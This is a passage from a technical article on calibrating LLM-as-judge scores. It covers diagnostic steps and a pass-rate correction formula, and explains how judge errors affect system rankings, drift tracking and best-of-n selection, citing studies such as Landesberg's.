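5. Look for merged levels. If the panel's average scores for items with the same judge score vary more than noise would allow, try a finer scale or the judge's probabilities for each score.
6. Regress the remaining gap on features such as length, then edit the texts to check whether a feature really changes the judge's score.
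7. Fit new weights to the judge's separate criterion scores. An improvement on the items set aside suggests that the weights were wrong.
8. If error remains, probe the model's internal activity where possible, or try another judge.

A gain from adding a feature in the later steps doesn't prove that the judge misjudges that feature. As in the Bridge method, unrelated mistakes can make a judge seem to undervalue whatever people value.

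Estimating an offset takes few anchors. Subasic and colleagues found that ten times as much data reduced the error of corrections fitted in one go by only 4.3%. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* reports that linear fits for one family of judges failed completely with five anchors. Around 100 anchors is a reasonable starting point for the first three steps, though detecting a modest preference for some feature usually takes more. None of these steps tests whether the judge reproduces the spread of opinion on a single item, which requires a separate comparison of distributions.

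### Which mismatch matters for which use

When systems are being ranked, severity doesn't matter if one judge scores everything. Criterion misalignment matters most, because it favours whichever system has the feature that the judge overrates. An uneven scale can also reverse the order of systems ranked by average score, even if the judge ranks every text correctly. Suppose a panel gives system A's two answers a 2 and a 5, for an average of 3.5, and gives both of system B's answers a 3. If a judge gives A's answers a 1 and a 4 and agrees with the panel on B's, A's average falls to 2.5, below B's 3.

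**Pass marks.** Severity and the cutoff nearest the pass mark matter most, and errors far from it are harmless. If only the overall pass rate matters, there is a correction that doesn't repair individual scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of bad answers it fails). If $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge passes, the estimated true rate is

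$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of one system's answers are good, the judge passes 60% of all its answers. If 90% of another system's answers are good, the judge passes 84%. The systems differ by 40 points in their share of good answers but by only 24 points in their pass rates. The formula recovers the true shares, 50% and 90%, from the pass rates.

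The estimate remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. That is a strong assumption for graded work, because a judge makes more mistakes when many answers are close to the pass mark. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of answers, for example by length.

To track scores over time, the people monitoring the judge need its severity to stay constant, or they have to measure every change in it. In Sunkavalli's audit, scores showed a false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Anchoring each version to 100 human-scored essays removed this decline on average, though a single set of anchors could leave an error of up to about 13 points either way. Monitoring weighted kappa instead would have detected the change between versions 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50.

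In best-of-n selection, a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Severity, compression and uneven cutoffs don't affect the choice, because a remapping that keeps distinct scores distinct and in the same order can't change which answer comes first. The choice depends on how well the judge orders answers to the same prompt, which an overall correlation measures poorly.

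In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. These reference scores came with the data, so they may not be human ratings. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

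Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts lead to worse answers all round, and both sets of scores reflect this, but it doesn't help anyone choose among answers to one prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Splitting the overall correlation accordingly gives

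$$0.47\approx\underbrace{0.41}_{\text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27}_{\text{within prompts, }0.06}$$

The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg attributes these ties to the judge using only about 20 different scores. His simulation suggests that this is a minor cause, because reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered the captured gain only from 57.6% to 54.9%. More likely, the judge would have given similar answers the same score even on a finer scale.

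Isotonic correction raised the overall correlation by an average of about 23% across five judges, but it lowered the captured gain by 0.3 percentage points. The higher correlation therefore came from better use of the scale, not better choices.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of the pairs were easy because they contained a deliberately bad answer. When the judge had to choose among four answers on a fixed budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

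A correction can change the choice if it uses more than the judge's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) predicts the reference score from the judge's score and the answer's length, then applies an isotonic correction to the prediction. In Landesberg's test, a correction of this kind raised the captured gain by 2.6 points, mainly by breaking ties. But it also lowered the judge's agreement with the reference on pairs of answers by 3.7 points, so length was not a good guide to which of two similar answers was better.
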